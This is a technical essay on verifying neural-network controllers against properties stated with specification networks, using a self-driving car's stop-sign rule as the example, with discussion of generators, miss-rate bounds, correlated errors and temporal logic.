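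A camera with two pixels might produce only images whose two brightness values are nearly equal. An autoencoder could store their average $m$ and return $(m, m)$. It would turn (0.8, 0.7) into (0.75, 0.75), where the largest pixel error is 0.05, and (0.9, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.5), where it is 0.4. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the property covers the first image but not the second. The filter is imperfect because the autoencoder can also reproduce images that could not occur. If all real images had brightness values below 0.6, it would still reproduce (1, 1) exactly, and the property would cover that image.

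To find out what the filter contributes, Xie and colleagues removed it from P2, their property about confident classification, and ran the original Marabou on the digit classifiers. The counterexamples were often random noise, and they found none that looked close to a digit from the dataset. They also show two counterexamples from the version with the filter, which they consider much more meaningful. This is weak evidence, because they selected the images and did not measure how closely the counterexamples resemble real digits.

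Every P2 task ended in a counterexample, so at least one image passed the filter each time, but real digits may not have. The filter excludes an image if even one pixel is reproduced with an error above $\varepsilon$, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.14. Xie and colleagues do not report how many real digits passed.

### Searching over a generator's inputs

In 2021, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, had already put a generator in front of the network under verification. They mainly used variational autoencoders. Training pushes the numbers in the bottleneck of such a network, called latent variables, towards a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Afterwards, the second half of the network works as a generator $G$, which turns a random list of latent variables $z$ into a new image. The property becomes

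$$\text{for all } z \in [-c, c]^d:\quad P\big(G(z),\ f(G(z))\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of latent variables and $c$ limits how far each may lie from zero. Static is no longer a possible counterexample, unless the generator can produce it.

Toledo and colleagues tested this on a small classifier for pictures of clothing. One of the 20 properties was that any image classified as a sneaker gets a higher score for "sandal" than for "shirt". They scored each counterexample by how well a larger, separately trained autoencoder could reproduce it, with 1 for a perfect copy. The median score was below 0.1 without the generator and above 0.6 with it. One of the three verifiers also proved 25 problems with the generator, whereas none had proved any without it. (The 25 probably include repetitions, since each tool ran five times on each property.)

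The score somewhat favours the method, because one autoencoder rates images that another one made. Counterexamples from the generator even tended to score higher than the median real image in the test set.

The number of violations found also depends on the generator. Toledo and colleagues tested ten properties of a network that steers a drone from camera images. Without a generator, an attack algorithm found violations of all ten. It found violations of six with a variational autoencoder, and of only two with a generative adversarial network, a generator trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The researchers did not run the verifiers, which could not handle networks this large, so the properties with no known violations remain unproved.

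It is also hard to say how much of the data a box of latent variables covers. Toledo and colleagues write that $c = 5$ covers 99.99994% of the distribution, but that figure is for a single latent variable. The whole box covers less as variables are added. With $c = 3$, it covers 99.7% for one variable, 99.5% for two (as in the clothing experiment), 76% for 100 and 25% for 512. The corners of the box are also much less probable than many points just outside its faces, so the box leaves out some images that are more typical than ones it includes.

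### The most typical 95%

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) presents a generator designed so that the region contains a known share of the data. The generator is a flow, an invertible network $F$ that turns latent variables into an image and can turn any image back into its latent variables. It therefore needs as many latent variables as the image has pixels.

Because $F$ is invertible, there is a formula for how probable the flow considers an image $x$. If $p_B$ is the density of the latent variables, the density of the images is

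$$p_D(x) = p_B(F^{-1}(x)) \cdot \left|\det \frac{\partial F^{-1}}{\partial x}\right|$$

The determinant measures how much the inverse flow stretches or squeezes space around $x$. In most flows it varies from image to image. Abu Zaid and colleagues build their flow to keep it constant, so one image is more probable than another exactly when its latent point is more probable than the other's. The most probable 95% of images then correspond to the most probable 95% of latent points.

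The main building block is a layer that splits the variables into two groups, leaves the first group $a$ unchanged and shifts the second group $b$ by an amount that depends on the first:

$$(a, b)\ \mapsto\ (a,\ b + m(a))$$

For example, if $m(a) = r(3a - 1)$, the point (2, 1) becomes (2, 6). Computing $m(2) = 5$ again and subtracting it undoes the step. The layer shifts points without changing the area of any region, so its determinant is always 1. The function $m$ can be any ReLU network, which keeps the flow within the linear arithmetic that solvers can decide. Further layers shift the other group, and linear layers can rescale the result by a constant factor.

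The latent variables follow a Laplace distribution instead of a normal one. Its density falls with the sum of the absolute values of the variables, so the most probable points form a region

$$|z_1| + |z_2| + \dots + |z_d| \le r$$

This is a ball in the Manhattan distance, which linear constraints can describe, unlike the Euclidean ball that a normal distribution would give.

For the one-pixel camera, suppose that the redness of real images is $x = 0.5 + 0.1z$, where $z$ has the density $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-|z|}$. The share of images within radius $r$ (those with $|z| \le r$) is then $1 - e^{-r}$. To include 95% of images, $r$ must be about 3.0, so the most typical 95% have a redness between 0.2 and 0.8. For 90%, $r$ is about 2.3 and the range is 0.27 to 0.73.

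The published version of *VeriFlow* (Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) again relies on a piecewise-linear flow and a region of chosen probability that is defined by linear constraints.

### What the VeriFlow experiments covered

The experiments in the 2024 version used the most typical 1%, not 95%. Abu Zaid and colleagues shrank handwritten digits to 10 by 10 pixels and trained a separate flow for each digit. They fed each flow's output into a classifier and gave the combined network to Marabou or to ERAN, a tool based on abstract interpretation. The classifiers had 1 to 15 layers and were about 90% accurate.

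One property was that the classifier is always confident when it labels an image as a 7 or an 8. This property failed with and without the flow, but the counterexamples resembled the digits only when the flow was used and were otherwise noise. As in Xie and colleagues' study, the evidence is a handful of pictures. Abu Zaid and colleagues say autoencoders give visually similar results, but the flow has the advantage of control over how typical the images must be.

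To test a property that held, the researchers asked whether the classifier labels everything in part of the 1% region as a 0. Both tools proved this within seconds at every depth, although Marabou was up to 70 times slower. When the researchers enlarged the region, Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a case that ERAN proved in 20 milliseconds. These runs did not cover the full 1% region, because its shape did not fit the kind of set that ERAN starts from.

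Even within the most typical 1%, some counterexamples did not look like digits. Abu Zaid and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the ball. The absolute values of the 100 latent variables usually sum to about 100. The ball for the most typical 1% has a radius of about 78, compared with 117 for 95%, so it contains the point where one variable is 78 and all the others are 0. In a random draw, the largest variable is typically around 5, so the flow was never trained to produce a sensible image from anything like that point. Solvers tend to return such extreme points, although random sampling would almost never reach them.

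As a partial remedy, the researchers tried a distribution in which the distance from the centre varies more. The ball containing the most typical 1% then has a radius of about 0.85, compared with a median distance of 2.7, so it is much smaller relative to the rest of the data. This produced better images, but the researchers still describe calibrating such regions as an open challenge.

The percentages also refer to the distribution the flow has learned. When the researchers checked, the latent variables of real digits did not closely match the assumed distribution. An engineer can at least measure the discrepancy by running new photographs backwards through the flow and counting how many fall inside the ball.

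### Fog and blur around one photograph

The methods so far try to describe all realistic images. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, describe realistic changes to one image. Their generator takes a photograph $x$ and latent variables $z$, and returns the same scene with, for example, more or less fog. The property is that the classifier $f$ keeps the correct label on every version within a radius $\delta$:

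$$\text{for all } \|z\| \le \delta:\quad f\big(G(x,\ \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x))\big) = \text{correct label}$$

The networks $\mu$ and $\sigma$ give the average and spread of the latent variables for that photograph. This is again a robustness property, but the distance between two images is now the difference in fog rather than in pixel values.

Image generators usually end in a sigmoid or another S-shaped function, which keeps each brightness value between 0 and 1. Linear arithmetic can't express such a curve. The formula still has to include it because its output feeds into the classifier, whereas a sigmoid at the end of a classifier can often be left out. The generator applies the function once for every number in the image, which is 784 times for a handwritten digit and 3,072 times for a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels.

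Wu and colleagues start by enclosing each sigmoid between two straight lines, and they tighten this approximation only where needed. A proof for the approximate system also holds for the exact one, but a counterexample may be spurious, so the program checks whether the counterexample's values lie on the true curves. If they don't, the program adds tighter bounds at those points and runs the solver again.

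Suppose a sigmoid's input lies between 0 and 4, where the curve rises from 0.5 to 0.98. The lower line connects the endpoints, so it passes through 0.74 at the input 2. The solver may therefore use an output of 0.75 there, although the true value is 0.88. The new lower bound rules this out by using two line segments that meet on the curve at 0.88. But the solver then has to consider inputs to the left and right of 2 separately, so adding such bounds everywhere from the start would take a lot of computation. The program adds at most 30 of these bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round.

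This modestly increased the average radius that Wu and colleagues could prove. For one pair of networks on slanted (sheared) digits, the largest provable $\delta$ was 0.104 with bounds alone, 0.139 with case splitting and 0.157 with refinement. Refinement increased the average time to 84 seconds, from 8 with case splitting. For fog on small colour photographs, the corresponding radii were 0.219, 0.273 and 0.287.

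They then tested several kinds of change on 100 correctly classified images each, with 20 minutes per image. The table gives the number of images proved robust for some of them:

| Change | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.2$ | $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Colour photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
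| Colour photographs, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

The radius $\delta$ has no physical unit such as metres of visibility, and its meaning changes with the photograph and the generator. Since the latent variables are normally distributed, each variable lies within 0.1 of its average in only 8% of draws, and within 0.5 in 38%. The share of draws in which several variables all lie that close is smaller. The 84 proofs for fog thus cover only a small part of the fog that the generator can produce. Although the title refers to real-world shifts, a program created the altered training images.

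Two classifiers trained by different methods had similar accuracy on the sheared digits from the generator, 79% and 80%. But at $\delta = 0.1$, Wu and colleagues could prove robustness for 37% of images with the first and 74% with the second. A classifier trained on the same kind of change reached 87%.

The verification competition has since included generators. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a generator takes a distance and four numbers representing the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the task is to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator.

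### What each restriction leaves out

The restrictions differ in what a proof covers, and in how easily someone can check whether it covers a particular photograph:

| Restriction | What a proof covers | Checking one photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (Xie and colleagues) | Every image reproduced to within $\varepsilon$ | Run the autoencoder |
| Box of latent variables (Toledo and colleagues) | Every image generated from the box | Search for latent variables that produce it |
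| Flow (Abu Zaid and colleagues) | The most typical share of images, according to the flow | Run the flow backwards |
| Changes to one image (Wu and colleagues) | Generated versions of a single photograph | Search for latent variables that produce it |

All of these restrictions weaken the property. This is intended to remove static from the search, but it also removes any real image that the extra network handles badly. An autoencoder trained on clean stop signs may reproduce a sign covered in graffiti as a clean one. The reconstruction error then exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the controller may do anything on that image without violating the property. A generator trained without images of snow can't produce a sign half covered by it, so the search never includes one. The solver's answer doesn't show that either image was left out.

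Choosing images by how typical they are works especially poorly for the stop-sign rule, because most road images contain no stop sign. In the one-pixel example, the controller with the constant 2.8 fails to brake between 0.75, where the detector starts to output yes, and 0.8. A search over the most typical 95% of images, up to 0.8, finds the failure. A search over the most typical 90%, up to 0.73, proves the rule only vacuously, because that region contains no stop signs. The remedy is to train the flow only on images with stop signs, much as Abu Zaid and colleagues trained one flow per digit.

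Rare signs remain a problem after that. If a car passes 1,000 stop signs a year and the proof covers the most typical 95%, about 50 encounters fall outside it. These probably include the bent, faded and snow-covered signs, where a controller most needs checking. Vandals and attackers can also deliberately make a sign atypical, so a frequency estimated from ordinary footage offers no protection against them.

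Raising the share to 99.9999% would help only if the flow described the rarest images accurately, but it has the least data on those. Engineers can instead collect more pictures of damaged signs and bad weather, though Wu and colleagues warn that photographing the same street under different conditions may be costly. Simulators are cheaper. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) recommend simulators for infrequent conditions such as fog and snow, but caution that a photo-realistic image is not necessarily a real one.

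Toledo and colleagues regard a network's behaviour outside its data distribution as undefined, and failures there as false reports. That is reasonable for images of static, but a car that meets an unusual sign still has to respond to it. An autoencoder or a flow could run in the car as a monitor, like the feature ranges that Cheng and colleagues recorded for the Audi network, and warn when an image falls outside the region that the proof covers. If the training data contained little snow, such a monitor might warn throughout a winter drive, and the car would need another safe way to respond.

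## What a proof is worth when the detector makes mistakes

A proof of the stop-sign rule covers the images on which the detector $g$ outputs yes. Those are not exactly the images that show a stop sign, because a trained detector sometimes misses a sign and sometimes reports one that isn't there.

If $g$ misses a sign, the property allows the controller $f$ to do anything on that image. The solver searches only for images on which $g$ outputs yes, so it never returns this one, and the developer doesn't find out about it. If $g$ reports a sign on an empty road, the property requires $f$ to brake. A controller that correctly keeps driving then violates the property, and the counterexample appears to show a controller error.

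### The four cases

Cheng and colleagues, who attached their detector to the late layers of the network under verification, put the possible combinations in a small table. Adapted to the stop sign, with made-up numbers for 100,000 images of which 2,000 show a sign, it looks like this:

| | Sign in the image | No sign in the image |
|---|---|---|
| $g$ outputs yes | $\alpha$: 1,900 images, $f$ provably brakes | $\beta$: 980 images, $f$ provably brakes without need |
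| $g$ outputs no | $\gamma$: 100 images, nothing proved | $1-\alpha-\beta-\gamma$: 97,020 images, nothing required |

The Greek letters stand for probabilities, so $\gamma$ is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a safety proof gives a statistical guarantee with probability $1 - \gamma$, or 99.9% in this example. They also require the network under verification to behave safely on every training image that the detector gets wrong in this way. For the stop sign, $f$ would have to brake on every training image whose sign $g$ misses. The probability of a failure is at most $\gamma$ even without this condition. The condition seems intended to exclude failures that the developers already have in their own data.

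The 99.9% is less impressive than it sounds, because $\gamma$ is a share of all images, and most images show no sign. Among the 2,000 images that do, the detector misses 100. Its miss rate is

$$\frac{\gamma}{\alpha + \gamma} = \frac{100}{2{,}000} = 5\%$$

so the controller may ignore one sign image in 20. A detector that never outputs yes would have a $\gamma$ of 2%. The rule would then be vacuously true of a controller that never brakes, and the guarantee would still be 98%.

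False alarms are a problem too. In the table, 980 of the 2,880 images on which $g$ outputs yes, about a third, show no sign. A controller that passes the check brakes on all of them. Lowering the detector's threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. In the extreme case, a detector that always outputs yes misses no signs but makes the car brake on every image.

### A bound from the miss rate

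A passenger cares less about the share of all images than about the chance that the car ignores a sign when there is one. The proof gives a bound on this chance. Suppose a solver has proved that $f$ brakes on every image for which $g$ outputs yes, and take any image that shows a stop sign and on which $f$ does not brake. The detector can't have output yes there, or the image would violate the proved rule. So $g$ missed the sign, and therefore

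$$P(f \text{ does not brake} \mid \text{sign}) \ \le\ P(g \text{ outputs no} \mid \text{sign}) = m$$

where $m$ is the detector's miss rate. The bound needs no assumption about how anyone trained the two networks or whether their errors are related.

The bound $m$ holds only if the proof covers every image. If the proof covers only the images that a filter or a generator allows, as in the methods of the previous section, the sign images outside that region also count as possible failures. If their share is $u$, the bound becomes $m + u$. A proof for the most typical 95% of sign images has a $u$ of 5%, so the bound cannot fall below 5% however much the detector improves.

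The miss rate itself has to come from testing. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 sign images independently from the traffic that the car will meet, and $g$ misses none of them. If its true miss rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

and for higher miss rates it would be lower still. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that $m$ is at most about 0.1%. In general, $n$ images without a miss give a limit of about $3/n$. A single miss among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%.

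For a car that passes 1,000 stop signs a year, a 0.1% failure rate means about one failure a year. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million sign images without a miss. Butler and Finelli argue more generally in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software requires. They write about conventional software, but the same arithmetic applies to networks.

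The tester should take one image from each of 3,000 different approaches to a stop sign, spread over the places, seasons and times of day in which the car will drive. A video camera running at 30 frames per second records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but if each sign stays in view for five seconds, those frames show only 20 different signs. When $g$ misses a sign because of graffiti or a low sun, it will probably miss it in most of the 150 frames of that approach. In the worst case, $g$ is either right on every frame of an approach or wrong on every frame, so the test amounts to 20 trials and the limit is about 14% instead of 0.1%.

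Another reason to count signs instead of frames is that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it, as Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Such a system overlooks a sign only if it misses every chance to store it, so the miss rate per frame can be a poor guide to how many signs it overlooks.

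### Why not test the controller directly?

An objection to the bound follows from the derivation above, though it does not appear in the papers on specification networks. To measure the miss rate, the tester needs labelled images of stop signs. The tester could run the controller on those same images and count how often it fails to brake.

This direct test gives a bound at least as tight, because once the rule is proved, $f$ can fail only on sign images that $g$ misses. Suppose that $g$ misses 12 of 3,000 sign images and that $f$ fails to brake on three of those 12. The detector's misses give a 95% limit of about 0.65% for the controller's failure rate. The controller's own failures give about 0.26%, without a second network or a solver. In the best case, neither network fails on any image and the two limits are equal.

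For a single controller and a good set of labelled images, the proof does not improve the estimate of how often the car ignores signs, so it must be useful for something else.

A proof may be useful because its bound can be reused. A laboratory can measure the miss rate of $g$ once, and the bound then applies to every controller that passes the proof. Running each new controller on the stored images also takes little effort, but the results become less reliable when developers do it repeatedly. A controller with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing a test on 3,000 images without an error. If a company submits 100 such controllers, about five will pass by luck, and a company that sees the images can tune its controller to them. The bound from the proof avoids both problems because it holds for every controller that satisfies the rule, however the company developed it. The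 only statistical risk is the original 5% chance that the laboratory was wrong about the miss rate of $g$.

The laboratory must not shop around in the same way, by testing detector after detector on the same images until one passes.

The proof also covers images without labels, including images that nobody has recorded. If a developer has a million unlabelled frames, running both networks on them will reveal every frame on which $g$ outputs yes and $f$ keeps driving. That requires no solver, but it says nothing about the next frame. A proof does, and this matters most when someone is looking for failures on purpose. An attacker who wants $f$ to ignore a stop sign has to find an alteration that $g$ misses too, because no other failures exist. The controller is then at least as hard to fool as the detector. (The converse does not hold, and an attacker who has a copy of $g$ can start by looking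 for its misses.)

If the car has enough computing power to run $g$ on board, it can get the same bound more simply by braking whenever either $f$ or $g$ indicates that it should. This satisfies the rule by construction for any $f$, and the car fails to brake for a sign only when both networks fail. It also brakes on all of the detector's false alarms, but so does a controller that has passed the proof. In that case, the proof means that the car doesn't need to run $g$ as well as $f$.

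### When both networks miss the same signs

The controller's failure rate can be far below the detector's miss rate. If $q$ is the share of the signs missed by $g$ that $f$ ignores as well, then under the proved rule

$$P(f \text{ does not brake} \mid \text{sign}) = q \cdot m$$

With a miss rate of 1%, the car ignores one sign in 5,000 if $q$ is 2%, and one in 125 if $q$ is 80%. Xie and colleagues advise using different data and architectures for the two networks, which is in effect an attempt to keep $q$ small. Its success depends on whether separately developed systems tend to fail on the same inputs.

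Software engineers faced this question long before neural networks were common. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and the system takes a majority vote of the results. If the programs fail independently, a joint failure should be very rare. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do, with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished.

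In a million further tests, six programs never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 126 times, a figure calculated from the reported test statistic. On two of the tests, eight programs failed. The students had made similar mistakes in the hard parts of the geometry. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the task. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them.

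Knight and Leveson warn that their result concerns one small problem. They conclude that the gain from using several versions may be smaller than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that several versions are useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies and found a similar result. The 48 accepted programs had 429 joint failures in a million tests, where independence predicts 115. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still helped a good deal, as single programs failed 387 times on average and groups of three failed 131 times.

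Trained networks have no specification to misread, but they face the same hard images and often learn from similar data. *HiBug2* (2025) compares four object detectors on cars and pedestrians in a set of driving images. It divides the images into groups with common features and finds the 10% of groups on which each detector does worst. These worst groups overlapped by 86% on average, compared with the roughly 10% expected if the detectors had unrelated weaknesses. *HiBug2* attributes the pattern to the difficulty of the task itself, which makes it less likely that a different architecture will give the detector different blind spots. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also found strongly correlated errors in two neural networks that classify small photographs.

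Better models may not solve the problem either. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate language models are more likely to agree when both are wrong. Answering questions is a different task from finding road signs, but the same explanation could plausibly apply to both, since improving a model removes the easy mistakes and leaves the hard cases. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) is more directly relevant to detectors built from vision-language models. It includes examples in which three separately trained models confidently gave the same wrong answer about an image. None of these studies measured $q$ for a stop-sign detector and a driving network, so they show only that a small $q$ can't be assumed.

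Results on deliberately altered signs are more mixed. Wang and colleagues tested the sign recognition of four commercial car models against attacks that researchers had designed to hide signs from publicly available detectors. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when the attacks were transferred to other detectors. On the commercial cars, the attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, but worked every time in the other two.

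Some commercial systems may make different errors from academic ones, but the memory for detected signs could also explain part of the 28 failures. An attack has to hide the sign at every moment when the system could store it, so a commercial network could share many of the academic models' errors on single images and still display the sign. The stop-sign rule applies to single images and has no such memory.

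### Finding out which network is at fault

Someone has to look at each counterexample to see which network is wrong. The controller is wrong if the image shows a stop sign, and the detector is wrong if it shows something else, such as a yield sign or a red balloon. This inspection is useful for debugging, but it can reveal only the detector's false alarms, because every counterexample is an image on which $g$ outputs yes. It can't reveal misses, which are the only detector errors that affect the bound.

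A developer can look for misses by reversing the query to ask for images on which $f$ brakes and $g$ detects no stop sign. Most of these will show other good reasons to brake, such as a pedestrian, but some may show a stop sign that the detector missed. Neither query returns images of signs that both networks miss. Finding those requires labelled images or a third network with different weaknesses.

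The usual remedy for a known fault is more training. Bensalem and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers use failures found by testing or verification as training images or as a basis for generating more. Retraining the detector requires a new proof and a new measurement of the miss rate. The images that revealed its errors can no longer serve as the test set, because the detector has learned from them.

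Developers can also try to make the detector more robust from the start. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, covers methods for training networks to withstand natural changes in images, with traffic signs among the test cases. Another option is to combine several detectors. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) proposes this for road signs, and *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) introduces measures of how reliable such a group is for individual objects in an image.

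For the stop-sign rule, combining detectors is easier than it looks. With three detectors, the developer can require the car to brake if any of them outputs yes:

$$(g_1 = \text{yes} \ \vee\ g_2 = \text{yes} \ \vee\ g_3 = \text{yes})\ \rightarrow\ f = \text{decelerate}$$

A rule that requires braking when any of three detectors reports a stop sign holds exactly when the ordinary rule holds for each detector separately. The solver can therefore check three small queries, each with the controller and one detector, instead of one query with all four networks. The new miss rate is the share of signs that all three detectors miss. If each misses 1% of signs and their misses are independent, the combined rate is one in a million. If half of each detector's misses are signs that all three miss, the combined rate is 0.5%, only half that of a single detector. The controller also has to brake whenever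 any detector raises a false alarm.

The argument about reuse applies best to the official reference network that Xie and colleagues suggest. The authority could fund a very large test of a single detector, and every manufacturer would benefit. But the shared network would also permit the same errors in all approved cars, and $q$ would be close to 1 for any controller trained to imitate it. Although the bound would still hold for each car, a type of damaged sign that the reference network misses could cause failures across every brand at once, whereas today different cars may fail at different signs.

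### Guarantees with a number, and models as assistants

A result such as "at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence" is weaker than what people usually expect from formal verification. Bensalem and colleagues think that nothing stronger is achievable for systems that learn. They argue that existing methods do not deliver the provable guarantees that safety-critical systems need, and that a guarantee of no failures at all is infeasible because the environment is uncertain. They propose to aim for statements of the form

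$$P(\text{err} \le \epsilon) > 1 - \delta$$

where err is the probability that the component is wrong, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small. The test with 3,000 images gives roughly such a statement about the detector, with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The solver's proof then carries it over to the controller.

Bensalem and colleagues also expect that a network alone will not be good enough, so they recommend a monitor that checks every input while the system runs. The monitor they sketch collects the network's features on past images, groups similar ones into boxes, and records how often the network was right in each box. It accepts a new image that falls into a box with a good record and rejects one that falls into a box with a bad record. The data in a box give an estimate of the error for images of that kind. A separate estimate covers how reliably the monitor can place future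 images. They leave combining the two estimates to future work.

Bensalem and colleagues consider one overall error rate sufficient if perception errors are independent of errors elsewhere in the system, but prefer an estimate for the particular input if the errors are correlated. Heavy rain, for example, can both hide a sign and lengthen the braking distance, so an average miss rate over all weather would understate the danger.

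*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) relies less on a single number. It is a research agenda for cars, drones and robots that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as those that process language and images together. Its 14 signatories include Daniel Neider, one of the inventors of neuro-symbolic verification. It treats foundation models as "constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles". A model may propose a specification, a translation or a piece of code, but the proposal is accepted only if it passes a check by an independent tool, such as a solver or a proof checker. If the check fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

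A stop-sign detector inside a property doesn't fit this scheme well. Within the proof, it is a trusted oracle, because no independent tool can check its answers. Zheng and colleagues therefore limit their demand to cases where correctness can be formally specified. They cite neuro-symbolic verification as one way to state properties that connect neural outputs with symbolic ones. They also warn that if perception leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene, all later reasoning can be formally correct but based on a false description.

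For that part of the problem, they rely on testing, on monitoring during operation and on components that report their uncertainty. A detector could output "unknown" for a sign half covered in snow, and the rule could require the car to slow down for "unknown" as well as for "yes". This would turn some misses into harmless braking, provided the detector outputs "unknown" when it would otherwise miss the sign. The examples of models that are wrong but report high confidence suggest that it sometimes won't.

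Zheng and colleagues also warn against merging proofs, test results and field data into a single confidence score, because each depends on different assumptions. The miss-rate bound combines a proof with a test result, so a developer should report the solver's proof about $f$ and $g$ separately from the number of signs $g$ missed, and include the conditions in which the tester took the pictures. If the cars go on sale in a country with different stop signs, the proof still holds, but the laboratory has to measure the miss rate again.

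## From braking on one image to stopping at the line

The rule so far applies to single images and requires the controller to command deceleration whenever the detector outputs yes. A driver at a stop sign must stop at a particular place, wait, and then drive on. Even with a perfect detector and a valid proof, a car can obey the rule and still cross the junction without stopping.

### Braking is not stopping

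The single-image rule doesn't specify how hard the car must brake. A car with speed $v$ that slows steadily at a rate $a$ comes to rest after a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) stops in about 32 m if it brakes at 3 m/s², and in about 965 m if it brakes at 0.1 m/s². If the sign comes into view 100 m before the line and the car brakes at the lower rate, it crosses the line at 47 km/h, even though the controller commanded deceleration on every image.

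The requirement to brake also ends too early. Suppose the sign stands level with the line, 3 m to the right of the camera, and the camera covers 30 degrees to each side. The sign then leaves the image about 5.2 m before the line. A car braking at 3 m/s² to stop exactly at the line is still travelling at 20 km/h at that point, and from then on the rule allows it to accelerate.

A wider camera angle keeps the sign in view even after the car has stopped at the line. The detector still outputs yes, so the rule still requires deceleration and the car may never leave.

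A controller that computes its command from the current image alone can't make the car stop at the line, wait and then drive on. If nothing else on the road moves, the image when the car stops is the same as the image three seconds later. The controller gives the same command both times, but the car should stay the first time and go the second. The controller needs some memory, or an extra input such as the time since the car stopped.

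### The rule in temporal logic

German traffic law requires a driver at a stop sign (sign 206) to stop and give way. In 2022, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned this and several other rules into formulas, using the traffic regulations, court decisions, legal commentaries and advice from lawyers. Their stop sign formula requires the car to stand in front of the stop line for a certain time before entering the intersection.

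Temporal logic adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". The stop-sign formula needs two of them. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment from now on", or within a given interval if it has a subscript. $\mathbf{O}$ means "at least once in the past". With shortened names for its terms, the formula is

$$\mathbf{G}\Big(\text{passing line} \wedge \text{at stop sign} \wedge \neg\,\text{traffic light on}\ \Rightarrow\ \mathbf{O}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,t]}\big(\text{line in front} \wedge \text{standing still}\big)\Big)$$

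Whenever the car passes the line at a stop sign with no traffic light operating, it must already have stood still in front of the line for $t$ seconds. Maierhofer and colleagues chose metric temporal logic because its operators can have time limits, while the plain "at every moment" operator of simpler temporal logics can't express a duration.

The car is "passing" the line if the line is in front of it now but not at the next time step. "In front" means less than 1 m away, and "standing still" means a speed of at most 0.1 m/s, to allow for measurement errors. The waiting time $t$ is 3 seconds. Maierhofer and colleagues chose these parameter values for their tests.

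The formula and the single-image rule disagree about some ordinary behaviour. The table assumes a detector that is always right and a camera that keeps the sign in view up to the line:

| What the car does | Single-image rule | Temporal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stands 0.5 m before the line for 3 seconds, then drives on | Broken, because the car accelerates with the sign in view | Obeyed |
| Brakes gently all the way and crosses at 47 km/h | Obeyed | Broken |
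| Stands 2 m before the line for 10 seconds, then drives on without another stop | Broken | Broken, because 2 m is too far from the line |
| Stands before the line for ever | Obeyed | Obeyed |

The third car could be second in a queue. Its stop behind another car doesn't count, and it has to stop again at the line. The last row shows that neither rule requires a car ever to move on.

Maierhofer and colleagues also assume that the stretch of road under evaluation contains only one intersection. The formula's "at least once in the past" has no time limit, so if there were more intersections, a stop at one would excuse the car from stopping at the next.

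Maierhofer and colleagues used the formula to check recorded traffic at two German intersections. About 90% of vehicles obeyed it. Most of the others rolled over the line at low speed, and some stopped on the line or just after it. The researchers consider 90% low, because most of the recorded vehicles never passed a stop sign and so automatically counted as obeying the rule. If three quarters of the vehicles had no stop sign, for example, the 10% that broke the rule would all be in the remaining quarter, so 40% of the drivers who faced a sign would have broken it.

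### Which terms still need a detector

In these tests, the terms came from a digital map and the recordings, not from a camera on the car. The map links each stretch of lane to its signs, stop line and traffic lights, and the recordings contain every vehicle's position and speed.

A car on the road can measure its speed well enough to know whether it is standing still. "Line in front" is harder to determine, since a 1 m error in the car's position is as large as the threshold. "At stop sign" can come from the map if the map is up to date, but the car needs a camera to detect a temporary sign at roadworks. At a junction with traffic lights, a stop sign applies when the lights are off, and even with a perfect map the car has to see whether they are.

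A separate formula covers the duty to give way to other vehicles. Broadly, the car may not enter the junction if it would force a vehicle with priority to brake, or would cross that vehicle's path too soon before or after it passes. To apply this rule, the car has to detect the other vehicles and predict where they will be. Maierhofer and colleagues assume an unobstructed view and leave out pedestrians and cyclists.

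An engineer could replace "at stop sign" in the formula with a specification network $g$. The formula would then describe the right behaviour over time, but only for the signs that $g$ detects.

### Rolling stops and school buses

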